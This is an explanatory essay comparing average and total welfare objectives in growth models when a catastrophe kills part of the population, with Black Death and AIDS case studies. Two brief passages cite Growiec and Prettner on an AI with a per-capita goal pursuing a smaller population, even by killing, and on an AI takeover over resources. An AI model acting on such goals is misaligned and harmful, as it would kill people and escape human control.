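# Average versus total welfare in growth models when a catastrophe kills part of the population

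## What the two welfare objectives count

Economists who use growth models to compare possible futures need a rule that turns each future into a single number for welfare. Two rules are common. The total objective adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each period, while the average objective takes welfare per living person, regardless of how many people there are. The choice matters most when a catastrophe kills only part of the population. It has become more pressing as economists weigh the growth that artificial intelligence could bring against the disasters it could cause.

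If a disease killed half of humanity but left every factory, road and house standing, the survivors would each have twice as much capital. Under standard assumptions, their consumption per person would rise by about a quarter. The world would then be better off under the average objective, even though it would have lost nearly half its welfare under the total objective.

### The model and its planner

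*Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell 2005) sets out the standard growth model. N people are alive, and all of them work. They share a stock of capital K, which consists of machines, buildings and other things made for use in production. Each year, people use this capital to produce output Y. They consume part of it and invest the rest, which adds to K. Consumption per person, c, is total consumption divided by N. Labor and capital both have diminishing returns. For example, a second truck helps a driver less than the first one did. Population growth spreads capital over more people, so a growing population has to keep investing to stop capital per person, K/N, from falling.

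Economists imagine a planner who chooses how much to invest so that the economy follows the possible path with the highest welfare score. The score starts from a utility function u(c), which measures how good a year is for a person who consumes c. The planner adds up utility over time, usually with a discount rate ρ that gives later years less weight. At a ρ of 1 percent, a year of welfare a century from now counts for about 37 percent as much as a year today, and at 3 percent it counts for about 5 percent.

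If everyone alive consumes the same amount, the two objectives are:

Total: W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Average: W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c(t)) dt

Here e^(−ρt) is the discount weight on time t, and the integral runs from today indefinitely into the future. The two objectives differ only in the factor N(t). The average at time t covers only the people alive then, so it excludes those who have died. An average over whole lives is a different calculation.

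### Where the two objectives come from

Economists often call the total objective Benthamite and the average objective Millian, after Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use both names in a list of goals that a very powerful AI might pursue on humanity's behalf. They point out that an AI with the Millian goal would aim for a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

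The labels are somewhat imprecise. *Population size and the social welfare functions of Bentham and Mill* (Nerlove, Razin and Sadka, 1982) traces the attribution of the average objective to Mill back to the economist Francis Edgeworth's review of a book by the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick himself favored the total, arguing in *Methods of Ethics* that a utilitarian should want population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its peak. He complained that economists of Malthus's school often assumed growth should stop where average happiness was highest.

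Growth theorists adopted the average objective partly for a technical reason. Frank Ramsey's founding paper of 1928 assumed a constant population, which makes N a fixed multiplier, so the two objectives rank every path the same way. Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, let the population grow forever and wanted to avoid discounting later generations merely because they come later. He compared consumption per worker across time, so that "mere numbers" gave no generation extra weight. He could find a best path this way, but not when he weighted each generation by its size.

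Shiell explains the problem with weighting welfare by population size without discounting the future. The planner can save now so that people consume more later, and that consumption counts for more because more people are alive to enjoy it. If the population grows without end, waiting a little longer is always better, so in the limit the planner saves everything and the consumption never happens. Koopmans concluded that anyone who weights welfare by population size in such a model must discount the future. He found this unwelcome, and described the per-capita approach as a "close escape for virtue".

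This argument is weak when applied to a catastrophe. Most economists who model AI risk discount the future anyway, and the total objective is finite if the discount rate exceeds the rate of population growth and utility is bounded. Koopmans also assumed a population path that no decision could change, whereas decisions about a mass-casualty event can affect how many people survive.

Shiell argues for the total on ethical grounds because it is impartial between people, and "a benevolent planner cares more about people than time". The average objective is impartial between years, so it gives a person less weight in a crowded year than in an emptier one. If a disaster kills half the population, each survivor's weight in the average doubles, so the average can stay the same while the number of lives halves.

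Growth economists still use per-capita welfare, although the original technical reason for it no longer applies. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) call it odd that the field has relied on this measure almost exclusively, though they do not claim that the total view is better. They compare Japan and Mexico between 1960 and 2019. Consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, while Japan's population grew by 30 percent and Mexico's tripled. Which country made more progress depends on whether the additional people count. In an earlier draft, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2024) write that a catastrophe that killed 20 percent of a country's people would be a profound tragedy even if individual consumption stayed constant, a case in which the average objective would show no change.

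### Putting a number on a year of life

To add up lives, the planner needs a zero point. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) sets the utility of being dead to zero. Any other number would do, but once it is fixed, the level of u(c) shows how a year of life compares with being dead. A year with positive utility is better than being dead. A year with zero utility is at the neutral level, where a person adds nothing to the total. A death at that level leaves the total unchanged, and a death below it would raise the total.

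The shape of the function matters as well. Jones uses a standard form,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

which becomes ū + log c when γ equals 1. The parameter γ measures curvature, that is, how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. For γ above 1 utility also has a ceiling, ū, which no amount of consumption can break through.

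The total objective depends on the constant ū. With γ = 2, the second term is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Without ū, every living person would lower the total, and mass death would count as an improvement. The average objective ranks partial losses the same way whatever ū is, because changing ū shifts every average by the same amount.

Economists choose ū by looking at what people give up to avoid dying. They work with the value of a year of life,

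v = u(c) / (u′(c) · c),

where u′(c) is marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of consumption. The numerator is what a year of life is worth in units of utility. Dividing by u′(c) turns it into dollars, and dividing by c turns the dollars into years of consumption. A v of 6 means that a year of life is worth as much as six years of average consumption. The figure normally exceeds 1 because the first meals and the first blankets of the year are worth far more than the last dollar spent, and a person who dies loses all of them.

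The dollar figures come largely from the labour market. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for an extra $1,000 a year, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Jones uses a value of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or about $250,000 per year of life. He divides this by consumption per person, which is around $40,000, and rounds the ratio to 6.

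Other calibrations are somewhat lower. Adhami and colleagues get 4.87 for 2006, from a value of life of $7.4 million and consumption of $38,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, keeps the $10 million but updates consumption to $56,000, which over 40 years implies a v of about 4.5. But $10 million is on the low side of official practice. The US Department of Transportation lists $13.2 million for 2023, which brings v back to 5.9. Six is a reasonable round figure for the United States.

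With γ = 2 and v = 6, ū has to be 7. Measuring consumption so that today's US average is c = 1 gives the function

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Utility today is 6 and marginal utility is 1, so v is 6 as required. Doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Suppose the disease that kills half of humanity raises survivors' consumption from 1 to 1.26. Utility per survivor rises from 6 to about 6.2, so the average objective rises by 3 percent. The total objective falls by 48 percent because only half as many people are alive.

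The function fits an average American better than it fits the world. Its neutral level is at c = 1/7, or about $5,700 a year, and many people who live on less show no sign of being indifferent to death. The logarithmic version with the same v of 6 puts the neutral level near $100. Adhami and colleagues use the logarithmic form and obtain a v just under 2 for Ethiopia in 2019 and an average of 2.7 across 101 countries, although they extrapolate those values from US data because good local estimates are scarce. The opposite verdicts on the disease remain when v is 2.7 and γ is still 2, with the average rising by 8 percent and the total falling by 46 percent.

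The function 7 − 1/c calls for more caution when consumption moves far from today's level. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) compares a fixed utility function of this type with what growth in the value of a statistical life implies. American lifetime utility has roughly doubled since 1940 by the first method and risen more than fivefold by the second. The second estimate is fragile, since an interest rate four percentage points higher would turn the gain into a loss of more than half. Even so, the gap is a reason to trust 7 − 1/c less for an AI-driven explosion of wealth than for moderate changes in consumption.

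### Partial loss and extinction

A catastrophe kills a share x of the population, where x is below 100 percent for a partial loss and equals 100 percent for extinction. As the figures below show, total welfare falls smoothly as x rises to 100 percent, while average welfare stays the same for any partial loss and drops abruptly at extinction. In these figures, survivors' consumption stays at today's level, which leaves out any gain from each survivor having more capital. Total welfare is expressed per member of the original population.

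| Share killed | Average objective | Total objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 99% | 6 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The average would stay at 6 even if only one person in a billion survived. If everyone dies, the average is undefined because there is nobody left to average over. Economists then set it to zero, the value they assign to being dead, and the average objective falls only at that step.

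The best-known models of AI risk contain only the first and last rows of this table. In Jones's 2023 model, society adopts AI and "with probability δ, every human dies"; otherwise everyone lives and grows richer. His 2025 paper on safety spending also has a single risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner multiply utility by the probability that humanity still exists. Jones uses a total objective, while Growiec and Prettner's formula has no population term and is, as they say, Millian (average) at face value. With a constant population, this difference doesn't affect the decision to adopt AI, because population size N multiplies welfare both with and without AI and so cancels. In Jones's model, N fails to cancel only when AI also lowers ordinary mortality, because the population then changes.

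The two objectives imply the same limit on acceptable risk when a catastrophe would kill everyone, but very different limits when it would kill only part of the population. Suppose that AI would permanently double consumption, raising utility from 6 to 6.5, but would immediately kill everyone with probability δ. Under both objectives, the planner adopts it as long as (1 − δ) × 6.5 exceeds 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 7.7 percent. If the catastrophe would instead kill half the population and survivors would still enjoy the doubled consumption, the highest acceptable risk under the total objective is 15.4 percent, twice as high because half as many people die. Under the average objective, the planner adopts the technology even if it is certain to kill half of humanity.

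## Why survivors can be richer when capital is left intact

In the standard growth model, a disaster that kills people but spares machines and buildings raises output per survivor. The size of the gain depends on how much capital contributes to production. Whether the gain lasts depends on whether the economy needs workers to maintain and expand its capital.

### The formula

Economists usually describe production with the Cobb–Douglas function,

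Y = K^α · (AN)^(1−α),

where K and N are again capital and population, and A is the productivity of each worker. The capital share α is the percentage rise in output when capital rises by 1 percent. It is about one third in standard calibrations. The two exponents sum to 1, so an economy with twice the people and twice the capital produces twice the output.

Dividing both sides by N gives output per person:

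Y/N = A^(1−α) · (K/N)^α.

If a catastrophe kills a share x of the population and spares all the capital, capital per person rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). Output per person then rises by that factor to the power α, which is

(1 − x)^(−α).

If half the population dies and capital is left intact, each survivor has twice as much capital. But if α, the exponent on capital in the production function, is one third, output per person rises by only 26 percent, because extra capital is less productive without extra workers. For example, a driver who inherits a second truck cannot drive both at once. Under full automation, α is 1 and output per person doubles, because the trucks no longer need drivers.

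The figures below are calculations from this formula, not published estimates.

| Share killed | Output per person, α = 1/3 | Total output, α = 1/3 | Output per person, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4% | −7% | +11% |
| 50% | +26% | −37% | +100% |
| 90% | +115% | −78% | +900% |

Total output doesn't change under full automation, because it no longer depends on the number of workers. If survivors save the same fraction of their income as before, their consumption rises by the same percentage as output per person.

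### Wages and the return on capital

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, expect wages to rise if half the population suddenly disappeared. Average wealth would rise too, because fewer people would own the same capital. Elsewhere they give round figures for the world economy that can be used to estimate these effects. Output is about $12,000 per person, of which $8,000 is labor income and $4,000 is income from capital. The capital stock is about $40,000 per person, so capital earns 10 percent a year before depreciation.

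After the loss, each survivor would have $80,000 of capital and produce about $15,100. Wages would rise to about $10,100 because labor would be scarcer relative to machines. The return on capital would fall from 10 percent to 6.3 percent because the extra machines would add less to output. With depreciation of 5 percent, the net return would drop from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. Income from capital would still rise to about $5,000 per person, since each survivor would own twice as much capital. *History shows COVID-19's economic fallout may be with us for decades* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2020) reports higher wages and lower interest rates after major European pandemics, and higher interest rates after wars, which also destroy capital.

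### Why the gain fades with ordinary capital

Capital wears out, and a smaller workforce replaces less of it. The Solow model, a simple growth model in which people save a fixed share of output, shows how quickly the survivors' gain shrinks as a result. Suppose that each year the population grows by 1 percent, productivity grows by 2 percent, and 5 percent of capital wears out. Before the catastrophe, annual investment equals 8 percent of the capital stock. Of this, 5 percentage points replace worn-out capital, and the other 3 equip a workforce that is growing in numbers and productivity.

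When half the population dies, total output and saving both fall by 37 percent. Investment drops to about 5 percent of the capital stock, just enough to replace what wears out. Capital then stops growing while the workforce's productive capacity keeps growing by 3 percent a year, so the survivors' advantage shrinks until the economy returns to its old growth path.

Groth (2010), in *Speed of adjustment and other issues*, derives the speed of this process near the long-run path. Writing δ for depreciation, g for productivity growth and n for population growth, the share of the gap that closes each year is

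(1 − α)(δ + g + n) = 2/3 × 8% ≈ 5.3%.

In the Solow model, if half the population dies, survivors at first have 26 percent more output per person than if nobody had died. The gap shrinks to 16 percent after ten years, 7 percent after 25 and 2 percent after 50, with half of it closing in about 13 years. Survivors' income still grows every year because productivity keeps rising, but it grows more slowly for a while, at first by about 1 percent a year instead of 2.

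The gain may last longer than this. Groth notes that a speed of 2 percent a year may fit the data better, which would lengthen the half-life to about 35 years. The model needs an α of about 0.75 to produce this speed, which is plausible only if "capital" includes people's skills. But skills die with the people who have them, so the formula for the survivors' gain should still use the lower α, which covers only physical capital. The initial gain is therefore still 26 percent.

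Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, explains that a steadily shrinking population keeps raising capital per person only if it shrinks faster than capital wears out. He considers this implausible for ordinary demographic decline, since populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year or less while capital depreciates by 3 to 5 percent or more.

### Why the gain lasts with fixed land or full automation

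Land doesn't wear out, and people can't produce much more of it, so survivors have more land each for as long as the population stays smaller. The size of this lasting gain depends on land's share of income, which replaces α in the formula. *Marginal Benefits of Population* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023) puts land's share at about one third in pre-industrial farming societies. It estimates that all natural resources together have earned between 2.5 and 6 percent of world income over the past half century. Losing half the population would permanently raise income per person by 26 percent if the share were one third, but by less than 4 percent if it were 5 percent. This is one reason to be careful about applying the experience of the Black Death to a modern economy.

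Full automation makes the gain last for a different reason. Output is proportional to capital, so neither output nor saving falls when people die. Capital keeps growing as it would have without the deaths, and at every later date fewer people share the same output. In Groth's formula, the speed of adjustment is zero when α equals 1.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models such an economy with the function Y = A·F(K, L + M), where L is human labor and M is the stock of computing power and robots. Because L and M are added together, a machine can replace each missing worker. Growiec and Prettner point out that machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people. If they are good enough substitutes, capital accumulation alone can keep the economy growing, which is impossible in the Cobb–Douglas case with α below 1.

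Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar result from the tasks that people and computers perform. Suppose that AI can do all work, and that all types of work are essential for growth. Output then becomes

Y = A · (Q + H),

where Q is computing power and H is human work, measured by the computing power needed to replace it. A here is the output from one unit of computing power. Before full automation, human labor and computing multiply each other. Afterwards they only add up, so deaths reduce H and leave the contribution of Q untouched. As computing power grows, H becomes a tiny part of the sum. In Restrepo's words, "we would not be missed".

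This economy approaches the +100 percent in the table as H becomes negligible. If human work makes up a share h of the sum, losing a share x of people multiplies output per person by (1 − hx)/(1 − x). If h is one third, losing half the population raises output per person by 67 percent.

The world could remain far from the limit for some time after AI learns to do every job. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. On these figures, eight billion brains supply at least 8,000 times as much computing power as the computers do. Restrepo expects computers to overtake brains eventually, citing an estimate that they could reach 10^54 operations per second in the long run.

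Some work may also be impossible to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if machines can never do some essential physical task, and cognitive and physical work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, labor keeps a constant share of income however much computing power there is. If that share were 20 percent, losing half the population would raise output per person by 74 percent instead of 100 percent. The gain would also fade if people had to pay for new computers out of savings, and half of it would disappear in about 43 years at the growth and depreciation rates used above.

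### When survivors gain less, or nothing

All these figures assume that the catastrophe spares capital. If it destroys a share z of capital as well as killing a share x of people, output per person changes by a factor of

((1 − z)/(1 − x))^α.

Alexandrie and Eden consider a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half the capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and the return on capital stay the same and nobody gains. If the war instead destroyed three quarters of the capital, survivors would be 21 percent poorer with α at one third and 50 percent poorer under full automation. Automation makes survivors' incomes more sensitive to the loss of machines as well as to the loss of people. The type of catastrophe therefore matters a great deal, because a pandemic leaves factories standing and a nuclear war does not.

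Capital that survives may be of little use without the people who ran it. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, while the Cobb–Douglas function implies a fall in output of only 37 percent. The difference depends largely on how easily capital can replace labor, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function and lower when capital replaces labor less easily. At an elasticity of 0.5, with capital earning a third of income before the disaster, output per survivor would rise by 3 percent after a loss of 10 percent of people, 20 percent after a loss of half and 43 percent after a loss of 90 percent. The gain could never exceed 50 percent, however few people were left. Jones makes the same point about natural resources, asking whether a single Robinson Crusoe on an earth full of them would really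 have an extremely high income.

Even this lower figure assumes that the survivors have the right mix of skills. A power station needs its engineers, and a chip factory needs suppliers, which would also be short of staff. Machines that nobody can run are in effect destroyed, so if half the population dies and this leaves half the machines idle, the gain is zero. There is therefore little reason to trust the 115 percent gain calculated for a 90 percent loss of population.

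Some evidence on how deaths affect survivors' wages comes from individual firms. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. The remaining workers' wages rose on average, mostly among colleagues in the same occupation. But when managers or workers in high-skilled or specialized jobs died, wages fell for colleagues in other occupations. The study concludes that firms face large costs in replacing workers. These firms could still hire from an otherwise intact labor market. Firms couldn't do that after a mass-casualty event, so losses of specialists would probably do more damage.

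To be richer, survivors also need to own the capital, or at least receive the income from it. In the example with world averages, wages rise from $8,000 to $10,100 when half the population dies. But if someone else takes all the income from capital, a survivor whose total income was $12,000 now has only the $10,100 wage, which is 16 percent less.

Ownership matters even more under full automation. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage settles at the value of the computing power their work saves. This wage doesn't depend on how many other workers there are, so deaths don't raise it. The whole gain comes from inheriting a larger share of the machines, so survivors who own none gain nothing.

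AI systems, rather than the survivors, might control the machines. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI with almost any open-ended goal would try to acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people over energy and raw materials. They expect a takeover to be irreversible. If an AI killed part of humanity in such a conflict, the assumption that the survivors inherited its data centers and robots would be hard to justify. Measured output per survivor could rise tenfold while the survivors' consumption fell.

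### Fewer people, fewer ideas

So far, productivity A has followed the same path whether or not people die. But people also produce the ideas that raise productivity, and a smaller population produces fewer of them. Jones models this by making the growth rate of A proportional to

N^λ · A^(−β).

The parameter λ measures how much research increases with the number of people, allowing for duplicated effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once, so survivors don't get more ideas per person when others die.

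In the long run, income per person in this model is proportional to population raised to a power of about one third. Losing half the population would eventually make income per person 21 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. This loss would cancel a 26 percent gain from capital even if the gain never faded, since 1.26 × 0.79 is about 1.

Survivors get the additional capital at once, while the missing ideas would have arrived over decades. A rough calculation combines the Solow model above with Jones's equation, using λ = 1, β = 3, and research that would otherwise have grown fast enough to raise productivity by 2 percent a year. In this calculation, if half the population dies, survivors are at first 26 percent richer than they would have been without the catastrophe, and 9 percent richer after ten years. The gain disappears after a little under 20 years, and after 50 years they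 are 16 percent poorer. If productivity would otherwise have grown by only 1 percent a year, the gain lasts about 26 years.

Eden and Kuruc also find that the effect on income reverses over time, in a model with fixed natural resources instead of capital that wears out. Additional people lower income at first by spreading resources more thinly and raise it later through ideas, so a loss of people raises income at first and lowers it later. Eden and Kuruc estimate that a 1 percent larger population eventually raises productivity by 0.2 to 0.5 percent, while the thinner spread of resources lowers income by 0.02 to 0.1 percent, for a net rise of about 0.1 to 0.5 percent. If this relationship held for large changes, losing half the population would lower long-run income by 7 to 29 percent.

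That is a big extrapolation, because their result applies to small changes around today's population. Their model also assumes that knowledge decays unless people maintain it, so a smaller population can keep less of it in use. Jones assumes that knowledge never decays. In his model, a population that falls once and then stays constant continues to get richer, though more slowly. Growth stops only if the population keeps shrinking. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and productivity initially grows by 1 percent a year, income levels off at 60 to 90 percent above its current level.

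Automated research would weaken this offset. Jones mentions that AI could keep living standards growing while the population declines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of equation as Jones but counts AI systems as researchers, with λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. With these values, losing half the population would lower long-run productivity by about 20 percent if people did all the research. If AI systems did 90 percent of it and kept running, total research would fall by 5 percent and long-run productivity by less than 2 percent. In Restrepo's model, once machines can do all scientific work, the stock of knowledge grows with computing power and hardly depends on population.

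A catastrophe that struck before AI could do most research would kill many of the people working to automate it. The survivors would then bear the full loss of ideas until they or their remaining machines finished automating research.

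## What past mass deaths did to survivors' incomes

The closest historical test of the survivors' gain is the Black Death, which reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed 30 to 50 percent of the people of Europe and the Middle East within five years. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, call it a comparatively "pure" population shock because buildings, equipment, land and livestock survived. Death rates also varied almost at random between cities, with no clear link to size, density or trade. Later changes in badly hit places are therefore more likely to have been caused by the deaths than by whatever had brought the plague there.

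### The Black Death

England was among the countries the plague hit hardest. About 55 percent of its people died in the first outbreak, and in 1377 its population was still about half what it had been before.

Survivors were poorer at first. Crops went unharvested and building projects stopped. Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by about 20 percent in two years, and output per person fell by 6 percent between 1348 and 1349. Consumer prices rose by 27 percent because there was as much money as before but fewer goods to buy, while a new law, the Statute of Laborers, limited wages. In Florence, where the authorities let urban wages rise, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 percent between 1348 and 1350. Output per person still fell slightly, so these workers got a bigger share of a smaller average income. Rural laborers, whose wages the authorities held down, became poorer.

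The lasting gain came later. English real wages rose until the middle of the fifteenth century, then fell as the population recovered. In northern Italy, wages and output per person rose by similar amounts in the fifty years after the plague. The model predicts this kind of lasting gain in an economy that depends on land. But the population stayed low partly because the plague kept returning. In many parts of Europe the population kept falling until about 1450, so the long rise in wages depended on further deaths.

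Some historians describe the period after the plague as a golden age for workers. Others doubt this because most of the evidence is daily wages, which don't show how many days people worked. By one estimate, English peasants worked 264 days a year before the plague and 200 to 210 after it. In that case, a 50 percent rise in the daily wage would have raised annual earnings by only about 16 percent.

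If workers chose the extra leisure, their welfare rose by more than their earnings. The historian John Hatcher thinks they couldn't find steady work, and that no average farm laborer could have found 250 days a year at the published rates. Those rates also come from large building sites and large farms, which were not typical. Jedwab and colleagues conclude that ordinary people's living standards rose, but that some accounts of a golden age may exaggerate the gain.

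Part of the rise in wages was a transfer from landlords. Under serfdom, landlords had paid workers less than they produced, and the shortage of labor weakened that system in Western Europe, though not in Eastern Europe. The richest tenth owned 65 to 70 percent of wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50 percent by 1450, according to figures mainly from Italy. A landless laborer could gain a lot from this transfer even if output per person hardly changed.

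It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the fall in population. Jedwab and colleagues calculate that losing 40 percent of the population would raise income per person by 50 percent only if land and other natural resources earned 75 to 80 percent of all income. If their share was nearer one third, the gain would be about 19 percent, and a much larger gain would need another cause, such as a change in institutions.

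The evidence from interest rates is also inconclusive. Several series show the expected fall after 1348. But one economist attributes the persistence of low rates to safer government debt, and another, using thousands of observations from 1200 onward, finds no change in the trend at the time of the plague.

Survivors' incomes do not always rise. In Spain, real wages and output per person both fell until the end of the fourteenth century, and although wages later rose, output per person did not. Spain was a frontier economy, with plenty of land and few people to work it, so more land per person was worth little. The loss of people also shrank markets and made it harder to specialize and trade.

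The same damage may explain why output per person rose less than wages in England. Across Europe, regions that lost 10 percent of their people to the plague had 13 to 15 percent fewer people in 1400 than they would have had without it, so the plague apparently did economic damage beyond the deaths themselves.

### The 1918 influenza

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, write that the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic killed 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States but had a minimal effect on output and on survivors' consumption. This death rate looks too high, since the usual estimate for the United States, about 675,000 deaths, is well under 1 percent of the population.

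The 1918 influenza pandemic is a weak test of the model. With a capital share of one third, losing 5 percent of the population would raise output per person by 1.7 percent, and losing 0.65 percent would raise it by 0.2 percent. Nobody could pick out such a small effect in years that also included the end of a world war, so the lack of a visible gain is not evidence against the model.

The case does show that consumption per survivor is a poor measure of a pandemic's harm. Martin and Pindyck estimate that society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of its consumption permanently to avoid future pandemics, even though their model assumes that pandemics don't change survivors' consumption.

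### Young's forecast for AIDS in South Africa

In *The Gift of the Dying*, the best-known modern study of a survivors' gain, Young (2004) forecast that the AIDS epidemic would make future South Africans richer, despite killing as many as 18 million people.

The model starts from the same kind of production function as before, with a capital share of 0.38. South Africans save 17.5 percent of output, 6 percent of capital wears out each year, and productivity stays constant.

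Young then lets households in the model respond to the higher wages that the deaths cause. He estimates from survey data that a 1 percent rise in wages leads women to work 0.44 percent more hours and men 0.17 percent more. Women whose time is worth more also have fewer children and keep them in school longer. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, also lowers births directly, because people avoid unprotected sex. Young estimates this effect from the birth histories of 7,276 women, and his estimate implies about a third fewer births at an infection rate of 25 percent.

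The main loss to survivors is in schooling. Young assumes that both parents die at the same moment and that their children leave school for good that day. Under this assumption, orphans born after 2005 get only a fifth as much schooling as other children. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since South African survey data suggest that losing both parents reduces a child's schooling by about 10 percent.

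Infections fade to zero over 50 years in the model. Half of infected adults die within nine years, and nobody receives treatment.

Young measures living standards as consumption per living person, minus the burden of work. He then asks by what constant percentage every later generation could be better off than without the epidemic, if the country saved the right amount at each date. This is an average objective, so it counts neither the dead nor people who are never born. The results for his five scenarios are:

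| Scenario | Assumptions | Permanent change in living standards |
|---|---|---|
| No HIV | No epidemic | 0 (reference) |
| Baseline | Orphans leave school, households respond to wages, HIV lowers births | +5.6% |
| Full schooling | As baseline, but orphans stay in school | +6.6% |
| No response to wages | As baseline, but households ignore the change in wages | +4.3% |
| No effect on births | As the previous row, but HIV does not lower births | −3.0% |

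In the baseline, the wage for a given amount of skilled labor rises to 11 percent above the no-HIV path by 2040. Output per person stays above that path for about 50 years, then drops slightly below it because of the lost schooling. The country could spread the gain over all later generations by saving more while output per person is above the path.

The last two rows show that the gain depends on HIV lowering births. Without that effect, a gain of 4.3 percent becomes a loss of 3 percent. Working-age adults die while children keep being born, so each remaining worker has more people to support, and output per person eventually falls to about three quarters of what it would have been. The simple formula for the survivors' gain leaves this out because it treats everyone as a worker.

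The 3 percent loss is probably too pessimistic, since it includes the harsh assumption about orphans. Young has no scenario that combines full schooling with unchanged births. Even so, most of the gain in his forecast comes from people never being born. He forecasts that the population would stay below 50 million for almost 50 years, instead of reaching 110 million by 2050. The gap of about 60 million people is more than three times the number of deaths.

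Young writes that this result concerns the welfare of survivors and is "not about the desirability of the wholesale slaughter of innocents". He calls the focus on per-capita outcomes "a particularly calloused notion" of welfare and says he would not judge the epidemic that way himself. He defends the focus by noting that economists have long used income per person to argue for slower population growth in poor countries. In his view, they can't then call a sharp slowdown in population growth an economic disaster.

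### Did HIV lower births?

The sign of Young's result depends on births, so critics have concentrated on his estimate of HIV infection's effect on them. Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan (2010) repeated that estimate with nearly the same data in *HIV and Fertility Revisited*. Young's birth histories go back to 1961, but South African infection rates are available only from 1990, so he set infection to zero for all earlier years, which make up two thirds of his observations.

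Using the full period, Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan also find that HIV lowers births, by about 29 percent at an infection rate of 25 percent. When they start the data in 1986, the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they use only 1990 to 1998, they find that HIV raises births by about 50 percent at the same infection rate. With this last estimate, a simplified version of Young's model predicts that future South Africans will be poorer than they would have been without the epidemic.

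The zeros were probably close to the truth, because the first national survey, in 1990, found that fewer than 1 percent of pregnant women were infected. The main difficulty is separating the effect of HIV on births from other influences over four decades, including the end of apartheid. In Young's own checks, the estimated fall in births at an infection rate of 25 percent ranged from 16 to 52 percent, depending on how he modeled the long-run trend.

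But an increase of 50 percent isn't believable either. Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan accept that it could be spurious and draw no general conclusion from it.

Surveys that tested individual women for HIV are more informative. Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan cite two such studies, covering twelve and thirteen African countries, and neither found a significant effect of local infection rates on births among uninfected women. Young (2007), in *In sorrow to bring forth children*, still argued that HIV was lowering births across sub-Saharan Africa, noting that women in affected places also said they wanted fewer children and used more contraception. The evidence from tested women seems stronger, which would put South Africa closer to the last row of the table than to the baseline.

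Studies of economic growth give little support to the idea that AIDS raised survivors' incomes. Cahu and Fall (2010), in *Accounting for the Effects of AIDS on Growth in Sub-Saharan Africa*, find lasting negative effects on growth in 46 countries between 1981 and 2007. *Does HIV/AIDS matter for economic growth in sub-Saharan Africa?* covers 241 regions in 25 countries from 2003 to 2012. It isolates the effect of HIV using distance from the first outbreak and differences in male circumcision, which lowers the risk of infection. It finds a negative but not statistically significant effect on economic growth, and no detectable effect on population growth, through which Young's gain would have to arise.

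### What happened after treatment spread

Young's forecast assumed that the epidemic would run its course without treatment, which was reasonable when he wrote. The South African government had announced free antiretroviral drugs in November 2003, but by March 2004 only 1,500 people were receiving them, and the health minister was recommending olive oil, lemon juice and garlic.

The drugs then spread widely. They don't cure HIV, but they keep people alive so effectively that people sometimes call them the Lazarus drug (Tompsett, 2019). By the early 2020s, more than five million South Africans were taking them. Annual AIDS deaths had fallen steeply since the middle of the 2000s, and total deaths were on course to stay far below 18 million. The census counted 51.8 million people in 2011 and 62 million in 2022, whereas Young had expected the population to stay below 50 million until around the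 middle of the century.

The demographic forecast was therefore wrong, but this doesn't test the economic one. South Africa's output per person was slightly lower in the early 2020s than a decade earlier, but the mass death in Young's model didn't happen, and nobody can observe how the country would have done without AIDS. Even economists who made similar assumptions about deaths disagreed about incomes. Crafts and Haacker's *Welfare Implications of HIV/AIDS* compares two forecasts for South Africa in 2010. In one, AIDS raised output per person by 9 percent, mainly through its effects on demand. In the other, AIDS lowered it by 8 percent, because the forecasters assumed that the epidemic would slow productivity growth year after year.

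Young considered treatment in a separate calculation. He found that South Africa could spend up to $8,800 a year on each AIDS patient and still give everyone the living standards they would have had without the epidemic. Generic drugs cost $292 a year or less at the time, so treatment was easily affordable by his figures.

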